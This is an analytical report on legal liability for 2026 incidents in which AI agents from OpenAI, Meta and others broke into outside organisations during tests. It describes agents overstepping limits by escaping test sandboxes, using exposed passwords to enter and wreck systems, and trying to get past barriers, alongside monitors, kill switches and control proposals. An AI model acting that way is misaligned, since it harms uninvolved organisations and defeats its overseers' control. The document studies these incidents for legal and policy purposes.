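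Little of this money would reach hacked organisations. Civil penalties go to public bodies, and a 2023 California statute sends profits surrendered in such cases to a fund for victims of consumer fraud. KPBS reports that the state wants "monetary damages", but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief".

The state's case could still help victims by bringing out information. The state alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that the company withheld "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). KPBS reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to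 produce its records, and organisations that never noticed an intrusion might learn they have a claim.

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. The complaint about unequal treatment is understandable, since agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems. But as a legal defence it has the same weakness as the tug owners' argument about radios, because similar failures at other companies don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

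Other states are still investigating. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena later that month.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's lawsuit began before the Hugging Face attack and mainly concerns what ChatGPT does to its users, especially children. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July. A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction.

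The motion would bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It also asks the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The state cites as evidence the intrusions at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian portal, and attempted hacks of US government websites (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

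A court normally requires a plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction to show that it will probably win and that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. The intrusions help to show danger, but they do less to show that Florida will win a case about a chatbot's effect on its users, because the agents in the July attack were running in an internal test. The state also argues that OpenAI's leaders have in effect endorsed its request by calling for government action: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But calling for rules that bind the whole industry does not mean they have agreed that OpenAI should stop work alone.

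OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that the company also offered to work with states on policies for all AI developers. No decision on the injunction is publicly known.

Florida's underlying claim is for strict liability, which applies to defective products and does not require proof of carelessness. In separate cases over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Even if courts reject that argument, strict liability would not automatically help a hacked company, because product liability in most American states has its own version of the economic loss rule.

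### Europe's new product rules mostly leave out companies

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product and expressly includes AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court may take account of its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The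 court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

These rules would help somebody whose private computer an agent wiped. They would do little for the victims of the 2026 intrusions:

| Limit in the directive | Effect on a hacked company |
|---|---|
| Only human beings can claim compensation | The company cannot use the directive, whatever it has lost |
| Property used only for professional purposes is excluded | Business servers do not count |
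| Data counts if it is destroyed or corrupted, and not used professionally | Copied business records do not count |
| Purely financial loss is not covered | Investigation costs and lost sales do not count |
| A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service | An internal research model may fall outside the rules |

The same limits would defeat many individuals' claims. If an agent copied a patient's medical record and left the original intact, the patient could not claim for lost data, but could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury. The patient might do better under the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. But those claims must be brought against an organisation that decides how to use personal data or handles it for somebody else. It is unsettled whether an operator takes on either role when its agent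 collects data that nobody asked for.

Another proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, could have helped businesses as well as individuals bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

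A hacked company's chances in Europe therefore depend on national law. German law generally protects listed rights, such as health and property, so a firm whose only loss is the cost of an investigator would normally need to show that the operator broke a law meant to protect it. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone at fault to make good the damage, and it does not generally exclude financial loss. The wholesaler whose price list the kitchen firm's agent copied would have a better claim in Paris than in Berlin or San Francisco, if it could prove that the kitchen firm was careless.

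## How is the loss divided among developer, deployer, tester and insurer?

A court would divide the loss according to each party's carelessness, and contracts and insurance could then shift much of it among the parties. The deployer will probably bear the largest share, because AI providers' standard terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, and ordinary insurance is poorly suited to attacks carried out by the insured's own software. Those terms do not bind the victim, who can still sue the developer. No court is publicly known to have divided a loss of this kind.

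### How courts divide fault

Suppose a deployer wants to test an agent built on a developer's model. It gives the agent credentials and a task, and hires an outside tester to set up a closed environment. The tester accidentally leaves a connection to the internet. The agent finds a password that the victim's staff published by mistake, logs in to the victim's servers and wrecks them. Replacing them costs $1 million. A jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer, 40% on the deployer, 20% on the tester and 10% on the victim.

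The victim bears its own $100,000. In California it could collect the other $900,000 from any one of the three defendants, because the state applies joint liability to economic losses. A defendant that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim. If one of them cannot pay, the rest normally cover the gap in proportion to their fault. The Indian Express cites an expert who compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

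Other states would treat the same verdict very differently.

| State | Rule | Most the victim could collect from the deployer alone | From all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Joint liability for economic loss | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Texas | Joint liability only for a defendant more than 50% at fault | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| Florida | Each defendant owes only its own share | $400,000 | $900,000 |
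| Maryland | Any fault by the victim defeats a negligence claim | Nothing | Nothing |

Texas and Florida also refuse compensation to a victim who is more than half at fault, whereas California only reduces it. The victim's share of the fault could be substantial in cases like those of 2026. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that Claude got into three organisations mostly by basic means, including weak passwords, exposed credentials and services that required no login. A jury would probably blame a victim more for these lapses than for a software flaw that nobody had discovered.

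Negligence law compares the carelessness of both sides, so an operator that persuades the court that nobody intended its AI agent's break-in can ask for lower damages if the victim's security was careless. This reduction is generally unavailable to someone who broke in deliberately.

Settlements can also change the division. If the developer in the illustration settles early for $200,000, and a California judge finds that it settled in good faith, the other two cannot claim contribution from it. They owe the remaining $700,000, although their own shares total only $600,000.

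### Meta and its tester

The 2026 break-ins during Irregular's tests show how hard it may be to agree on each party's percentage of the loss. Meta blamed its model's internet access on "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, reports that Anthropic had described that issue as a misunderstanding between itself and its tester. Irregular considers the two problems the same, but Meta blamed Irregular, while Anthropic, another customer, accepted part of the blame.

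Irregular did not deny that its environment was at fault, so Meta could reasonably argue that Irregular should bear a large share of the loss. But Meta trained the model that broke in, and a court would also want to know who controlled the network settings, what each company had agreed to check, and whether Meta could have tested the connection before starting its model. The companies have not published their contract, and no known lawsuit has raised these questions.

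A developer may be liable to the victim even if its contractor was at fault. Under the "peculiar risk" doctrine, someone who hires a contractor for unusually dangerous work can be liable to bystanders for the contractor's carelessness. Courts developed the doctrine for physical dangers such as excavation and blasting, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a hacking test. If it did, Meta would have to pay the victim and then try to recover the money from Irregular.

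The difference matters because testers are much smaller than the developers they serve. Griffin and Metz report that Irregular, founded in 2023, raised $80 million in 2025 and says its annual revenue is in the millions. A victim with a very large loss would prefer to collect from Meta, and could do so under joint liability even if the jury assigned most of the fault to Irregular.

### A program is its user's instrument

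An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer was careful. The employer can avoid paying if the employee was on a purely personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that a company cannot use this defense for an AI agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an AI agent is not an employee who could go on a frolic.

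The law firm's conclusion that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does is too broad for negligence claims. The driver of a van whose brakes fail without warning, for example, is not automatically liable. Treating the agent as an instrument removes the frolic excuse, but the victim still has to find a person or company that was careless in building, testing or using it. Treating the agent as an employee would often be worse for the deployer, because an employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness, such as a van driver's careless driving.

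The best-known case about an AI system's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, for which the airline had to take reasonable care. The decision supports holding a deployer responsible for its own agent, but it does not show how to divide a loss between deployer and developer, because the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot's supplier owed.

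An agent has several users, including the kitchen firm and the employee who typed the request. The employee rarely pays, because victims usually sue the employer and California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

### What the providers' contracts require

OpenAI added a clause on agents to its terms in September, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' contracts. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access and instructions to give its agents, which it calls "dots", and are responsible for actions the agents take on their behalf. Customers must also set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. A deployer might argue that a break-in nobody requested was not done on its behalf, but it would then have to explain why its limits and reviews had not prevented the break-in.

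In return, these terms promise to cover business customers against outsiders' claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. OpenAI withdraws this indemnity if the customer ignored or did not use its relevant safety features, and excludes test versions of its products. The indemnity would not cover a claim over wrecked servers.

Under Anthropic's business terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic covers claims that a customer's permitted use of its services violates intellectual property rights. In ConductAtlas's copy of the May 2026 version, the customer covers claims against Anthropic that relate to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. If the kitchen firm's agent ran on Claude and the wholesaler sued Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that the claim related to the firm's input, its request for prices. The firm might then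 have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own.

The parties may also have unequal amounts at risk. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, limited each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months but exempted indemnities from that limit. For products still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* offer no indemnity and limit the company's liability to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less.

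The intellectual property promise might occasionally help after a break-in, because a wholesaler's confidential discounts could be trade secrets and the 2024 version expressly covered trade secret claims. But it excluded claims arising from the customer's prompts, and any use that the customer should have known would violate someone's rights. The kitchen firm could say it had asked only for public prices, but Anthropic could reply that the claim arose from that request.

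Meta proposed broader wording, under which business customers would be "solely responsible" for its AI features and the resulting content. It paused the change in November after objections mainly about its web crawlers. Meta's *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) says the company will consult publishers and regulators further in early 2027. The pause covers four documents, listed in Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026), but not the separate Business AI Terms. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), those terms require customers to cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over their use of its Business Agents, which answer shoppers' questions on services such as WhatsApp.

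Large customers may be able to negotiate their contracts. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends a contract schedule listing the systems an agent may enter and the steps that need human approval. The firm is advising providers, which might otherwise be liable for everything an agent could foreseeably do. But a schedule could protect a deployer equally well. If the agent entered an unlisted system, the deployer could show that the provider's product had exceeded a written limit. Providers seldom promise more than reasonable care, and Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* reports that suppliers in Britain usually refuse to guarantee an agent's conduct.

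These terms do not take away the claim of an outsider such as the wholesaler, because a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. The wholesaler can sue the developer for negligence even if the deployer has promised to take all responsibility, and a liability cap of one year's fees does not apply to its claim. The contract may help the wholesaler, as evidence that the deployer knew its agent needed limits and supervision. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would restrict developers' ability to impose such terms on deployers.

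### One million dollars under two contract terms

The figures below continue the invented case of the wrecked servers, under California's rules. The first contract caps the developer's liability to the deployer at a year's fees, here $24,000. In the second, the deployer indemnifies the developer in full. The tester has no such terms with anyone. The calculation assumes that a court would enforce both contracts and apply the cap to a contribution claim.

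| Illustration | Victim | Developer | Deployer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Liability limit; victim collects from the deployer | $100,000 | $24,000 | $676,000 | $200,000 |
| Liability limit; victim collects from the developer | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Indemnity | $100,000 | $0 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Indemnity, but the deployer has only $250,000 | $100,000 | $390,000 | $250,000 | $260,000 |

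Because of the liability limit, the developer's cost depends on whom the victim sues. If the deployer pays the victim first, it can recover only $24,000 of the developer's $300,000 share. If the developer pays first, the limit does not reduce what it owes the victim, and it still bears its full $300,000 share.

The indemnity protects the developer whichever company the victim sues, but only while the deployer can pay. In the last row, the deployer falls $150,000 short of its own share of the fault. The developer and tester cover the shortfall in the ratio 30 to 20, adding $90,000 and $60,000 to their shares. The developer still has a contractual claim against the deployer for the $390,000 it paid, but the deployer has no money left. A developer that relies on indemnities from small firms therefore has reason to check whether those firms are insured.

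### When the insured's own agent is the intruder

The victim may get money fastest from its own cyber insurance. To the victim, the attack is an ordinary intrusion, and cyber policies commonly pay for investigators, data recovery and lost income. The insurer can then take over the victim's claim and sue the operator, so the first lawsuit to recover the losses might well come from an insurer.

The operator's policies are a worse fit. Their wording varies, but the usual American forms would work roughly as follows.

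| Operator's policy | What it usually covers | If the operator's agent breaks in elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, own losses | Costs of an attack on the operator's systems | Little or nothing, since nobody attacked the operator |
| Cyber, claims by others | Claims after the operator's security fails | Uncertain; some policies cover harmful code sent from the operator's systems |
| General liability | Accidental injury and damage to physical property | Possibly an injured patient or a wrecked server, but not lost data or an investigator's bill |
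| Technology errors and omissions | Financial loss caused by faulty technology services | The likeliest source for a developer or tester, if the policy covers claims by strangers |

Whether the operator's insurance covers the loss depends largely on whether anybody attacked the operator. Many cyber policies pay only if the insured firm's security failed. If a planted instruction hijacks the kitchen firm's agent, the firm can say that this happened. If the agent uses a password it found on its own, the firm's security may have worked perfectly, so the firm is less likely to be covered, even though the wholesaler's loss is the same.

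General liability policies normally cover harm only if an accident caused it, and an insurer might object that the agent logged in deliberately. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), holding that an employee's deliberate abuse of a child could still be an accident from the point of view of an employer accused of careless hiring and supervision. A deployer accused of supervising its agent carelessly could likewise argue that the login was an accident from the deployer's point of view.

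Indemnities create another gap. Liability policies often exclude obligations that a company has only because it agreed to them by contract, though general liability policies make exceptions for some injuries and property damage. In the illustration, the deployer's insurer might cover the $400,000 that reflects the deployer's own fault and refuse the other $300,000.

### Exclusions and policies for AI

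Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, defined to include systems that produce text or code. An agent that writes commands would probably fall within that definition. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further and introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI in some professional and management liability policies. These exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so a deployer needs to check its renewal documents.

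Insurers have reason to be cautious because many customers use the same model. They can usually pay for one firm's accident from the premiums of firms that had none, but a faulty update to that model could cause thousands of accidents in the same week.

Other insurers are willing to cover AI. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability policies with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, audits them against its own standard. A buyer should check whether a policy covers damage to strangers, because one that pays only when an AI system performs worse than promised would not help the kitchen firm, whose agent delivered exactly the spreadsheet it was asked for.

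Insurance coverage also depends on what the operator knew. California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for an insured's wilful acts but allows them to cover negligence. A victim that proves an intrusion was deliberate may therefore be unable to collect from the operator's insurer. This matters little if the operator is OpenAI, but it could leave the victim of a small firm with nothing. The code also bars insurers from paying penalties that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI itself would have to pay any such penalties in California's lawsuit.

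## Which rules of liability would best prevent unintended attacks?

Strict liability for developers, combined with safety rules for dangerous tests, would probably prevent more unintended attacks than today's negligence law. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agents do to outsiders even if it took care. This deters developers only if someone can trace the harm to them and they have the money to pay, so the law would also need to require logs, notice to victims and insurance. Negligence law is probably the better rule for businesses that only deploy an agent. These conclusions rest on economic reasoning, because nobody has measured how any of these rules affects attacks by AI agents.

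### Why careful developers may still run too many agents

Under the Hand formula, a developer is not negligent if it declines to spend $200,000 to remove a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected harm of $100,000 falls on outsiders, so the developer can ignore it when deciding how many tests to run.

Suppose the developer can run up to five batches of hacking tests a year, each with that remaining risk. The developer learns the most from the first batches.

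| Batch | Value to the developer | Expected harm to outsiders | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500,000 | $100,000 | Runs | Runs |
| Second | $300,000 | $100,000 | Runs | Runs |
| Third | $150,000 | $100,000 | Runs | Runs |
| Fourth | $80,000 | $100,000 | Runs | Cancelled |
| Fifth | $30,000 | $100,000 | Runs | Cancelled |

The last two batches are worth $110,000 to the developer and cause $200,000 of expected harm, so cancelling them produces a net gain of $90,000. The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in 1980. Negligence and strict liability both give a developer reason to take worthwhile precautions, but only strict liability gives it reason to consider whether a carefully run test is worth the remaining risk. A court could in theory find the fourth batch negligent, but it would need to know what the batch was worth to the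 developer.

American courts already apply strict liability to blasting. A company that blasts rock generally pays for the damage to a neighbour's house even if its engineers made no mistake. Hacking tests are similar in that care reduces the danger without removing it, and the people at risk gain little from the work.

Strict liability also spares the victim from proving what went wrong inside the developer's company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, made this argument in Europe, warning that claimants would struggle to get the evidence a fault-based rule requires. But strict liability does not by itself change which losses courts compensate. If a court refused to compensate $8 million of the $10 million loss because it was purely financial, the developer would expect to pay only $20,000 per batch and would again run all five.

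The advantages of negligence are that it needs no new statute and rewards developers that can show they took care. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply established principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

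### Firms that cannot pay and harm that nobody can trace

Neither rule does much to deter a firm that doesn't expect to pay. Suppose a small firm runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $10 million in harm, and a $20,000 precaution would remove the risk.

| Situation | Expected harm | What the firm expects to pay | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full and victims always trace the agent | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
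| It has only $500,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | No |
| It can pay, but victims trace one intrusion in ten | $100,000 | $10,000 | No |
| It has only $500,000, and victims trace one in ten | $100,000 | $500 | No |

Compulsory insurance would help in the second case. An insurer that had to pay the full $10 million would charge for the risk and could offer a discount for the precaution. A law could also make the developer behind a small deployer pay.

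Courts could make up for untraced harm by multiplying damages. If one intrusion in ten is traced, a court would have to award ten times the loss. The award here would be $100 million, which few firms could pay. It is more practical to trace more intrusions through logs, signed requests from agents and a duty to notify victims. Under any rule of liability, the Indian organisations that had noticed nothing would have had nobody to sue until the developers came forward.

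### Holding the developer to the standard of a manufacturer

Product liability is a narrower form of strict liability, because the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. It puts pressure on the company that can fix a model for all its customers at once. A model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat developers of the most capable AI models as manufacturers, and would have courts consider a model's control mechanisms, security and testing before release when deciding whether it was defective.

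It is hard to decide what counts as a defect in an agent that chooses its own steps. Courts often ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design, which raises many of the same questions as whether it took reasonable care. In OpenAI's tests, which allow an unusually clear comparison, GPT-6 Astra tried to get past barriers much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A plaintiff could cite Astra as proof that a safer design was possible. That argument would be persuasive for copies of Sol that OpenAI supplied after Astra came out, but much less so for earlier ones.

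The Future of Life Institute's other model bill goes further. Its full text would let people who suffer catastrophic harm from a frontier model recover damages without proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control (Future of Life Institute, 2026). According to the institute's summary, the bill also exempts deployers and voids contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. However, a rule limited to catastrophes would not have covered the intrusions known so far.

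### Prison for recklessness

Criminal law can deter people who are not worried about damages. An executive may care little about a fine that the company pays, and someone running a firm with no money has little to lose in a civil suit, but both fear prison. Making it a crime to recklessly let an agent break into a system would also cover break-ins that nobody intended, which present hacking laws do not.

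Recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a serious risk. This covers a manager who sees an alert and lets the test continue but not one who never looked, so the offence could reward ignorance. A legislature can avoid this by also punishing people who had reason to know of the risk, but it would then be sending people to prison for something close to carelessness. Prosecutors must also prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction does not necessarily compensate the victim.

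### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Liability costs a developer nothing until somebody suffers a loss and claims for it. The escapes at OpenAI in May and June led to no known claim, but a regulator with access to the tests could have ordered a stop. A safety rule also works the same way even if the company is not rich or a victim cannot identify the company.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made this case in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They asked for binding government safety standards and for independent examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress combine the two approaches. Its proposals include duties to test for agentic behaviour and to monitor and report harm after release, and a rule that makes a responsible person or company liable when a model acts without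 human oversight.

Regulators usually know less than developers about how a model works, and their rules can be out of date before they take effect, as Europe's late technical standards show. Rules therefore suit precautions whose value is already clear. Since July, these have included isolating hacking tests, monitoring them and stopping after a serious alert. Liability is more useful for risks that nobody has thought of yet, because regulators don't have to predict them.

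### Objections to stricter rules

Strict liability can discourage useful security testing. Outsiders learn about the dangers of new models from tests such as ExploitGym, but they don't pay the developer for that knowledge. Suppose the fourth batch in the table would give outsiders $60,000 of useful knowledge on top of its $80,000 value to the developer. The batch would be worth running, because its total value of $140,000 exceeds the expected harm of $100,000. But a strictly liable developer would cancel it, because the developer would bear all of the expected harm and gain only $80,000.

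The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has asked whether safe harbours or liability waivers should protect genuine research. A waiver would keep the fourth batch going by making strangers pay for any accident. A public grant of slightly more than $20,000 would also keep it going, and victims could still claim compensation. The objection that liability deters research is stronger against criminal liability, because grants and insurance can't protect a tester from prison.

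Strict liability for every deployer would be hard on the kitchen firm, which cannot inspect or retrain the model it uses. If only developers were liable, the firm would bear the cost only through higher prices. If developers expected to pay $50 million a year and had a million business customers, the average cost would be $50 per customer per year. But exempting deployers entirely would go too far, because the kitchen firm would have little reason to take even cheap precautions, such as blocking outside passwords, if the developer always paid. Keeping deployers liable for their own negligence would preserve that reason.

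Strict liability could discourage developers from disclosing attacks by their agents. Suppose an agent has caused a $1 million loss and the victim has a 10% chance of discovering whose agent it was. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $100,000 if it stays silent and $1 million if it comes forward. Under negligence law, it would have less reason to stay silent, because it could come forward and still argue that it had been careful. Under strict liability, the penalty for being caught concealing the attack would have to exceed $9 million to make disclosure cheaper. Without a well-enforced duty to notify, strict liability could therefore leave victims knowing less than they do now.

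**Competition with China.** Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two of Senator Hawley's earlier bills, including one on product liability, would set back American AI and the economy. Liability adds a cost that a foreign rival may escape, but $10 million is less than five hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. If accidents are rare, costs of that size will not decide a race with China. If accidents are so common that liability for them slows American developers, other American companies are already paying for the damage. The objection is stronger against rules that make every developer wait for approval, because they delay even safe models.

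### The Senate hearing and the "morally binding" pledge

A Senate subcommittee debated these choices on 30 September 2026. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that AI companies should follow the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He opposed letting the companies write their own regulations or exempting them from antitrust law so that they could coordinate.

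Other Republicans, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Democrats mostly wanted mandatory standards and reviews. Among the witnesses, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended embedding evaluators in AI companies and requiring that agents' chain of thought be preserved. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents and warned that agents do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

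The White House prefers voluntary commitments, which can take effect at once and change as quickly as the technology. The day before the hearing, it announced that AI executives had signed a document setting out layers of controls and audits, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could decide to stop being morally bound. Companies can weaken even public promises, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development. The FTC might be able to bring a deception case over a broken pledge, but the pledge does not give a hacked company a legal claim.

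The administration has since become somewhat more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Bills that would make companies pay

California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for critical harms that their models caused or materially enabled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Three later state bills on the most capable models left developer liability out, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act would instead give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in return for publishing information about their models, according to VentureBeat (2025).

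The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, has separate tests for operators and developers. As MeriTalk describes them, an operator would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

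The operator's test leaves a court to decide whether the operator or the agent must be reckless. If it is the operator, the kitchen firm would probably escape liability, because it had not consciously ignored a known danger. The developer's test is easier to meet. Leading developers measure their models' hacking skills and publish the results, so they can hardly deny knowing about those skills. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which makes the test close to negligence, with prison as a possible penalty. Hawley had earlier described a narrower rule for companies that actually knew what their agents could do.

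The bill would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI, which was both developer and operator in July, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face. The prosecutor could instead cite the missing monitor and the warnings of May and June. OpenAI could reply that it had used a sandbox and repaired the package store before it resumed testing. The prospect of arguing this before a jury might also have led staff to stop the June run.

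The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin in September 2025, uses product liability. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* lets a claimant rely on careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. It counts financial injury as harm, which would remove one of the biggest obstacles to claims over copied data. Even so, it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly:

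- The claims over design and defects depend on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI never sold or distributed the research model behind most of the agents. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, but with safeguards that the test left out.
- The section on lawsuits names individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as possible plaintiffs. Other parts of the bill refer to harm to businesses, but a company such as Hugging Face might not be able to sue.
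- A deployer is liable mainly if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Giving an agent the open internet and no rule on passwords is probably neither, so the bill itself would give the kitchen firm little reason to be careful.

If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill lets the victim hold the deployer liable instead. This gives businesses a reason to avoid models from companies they could never pursue in court, and it partly answers the objection about foreign rivals. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes the concern that this would be unfair. Retroactive liability also wouldn't help prevent attacks, because it can't change how much care companies took in the past.

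Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would create similar claims (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). A newer House proposal, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Of the bills based on lawsuits, it is aimed most directly at helping victims such as Hugging Face. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

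### Bills that would act before harm

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to combining liability with safety rules. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had taken care, this would be strict liability for the kind of harm Hugging Face suffered. Different OpenAI employees had separately seen the message board and the route to the internet, and a government evaluator there might have connected the two. OpenAI could still have argued that a hacking test is part of evaluating a model and not yet internal use.

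Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. It is unclear whether that would have covered a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent reviewers and has no binding federal safety standards. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), its original version, by Jay Obernolte and Trahan, would have overridden some state laws on how companies build models. Neither the revised version nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws.

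The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and penalties could reach up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). OpenAI already had the power to stop its tests in June and did not use it. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. A rehearsed shutdown might still have found the last version of the research model before 29 July.

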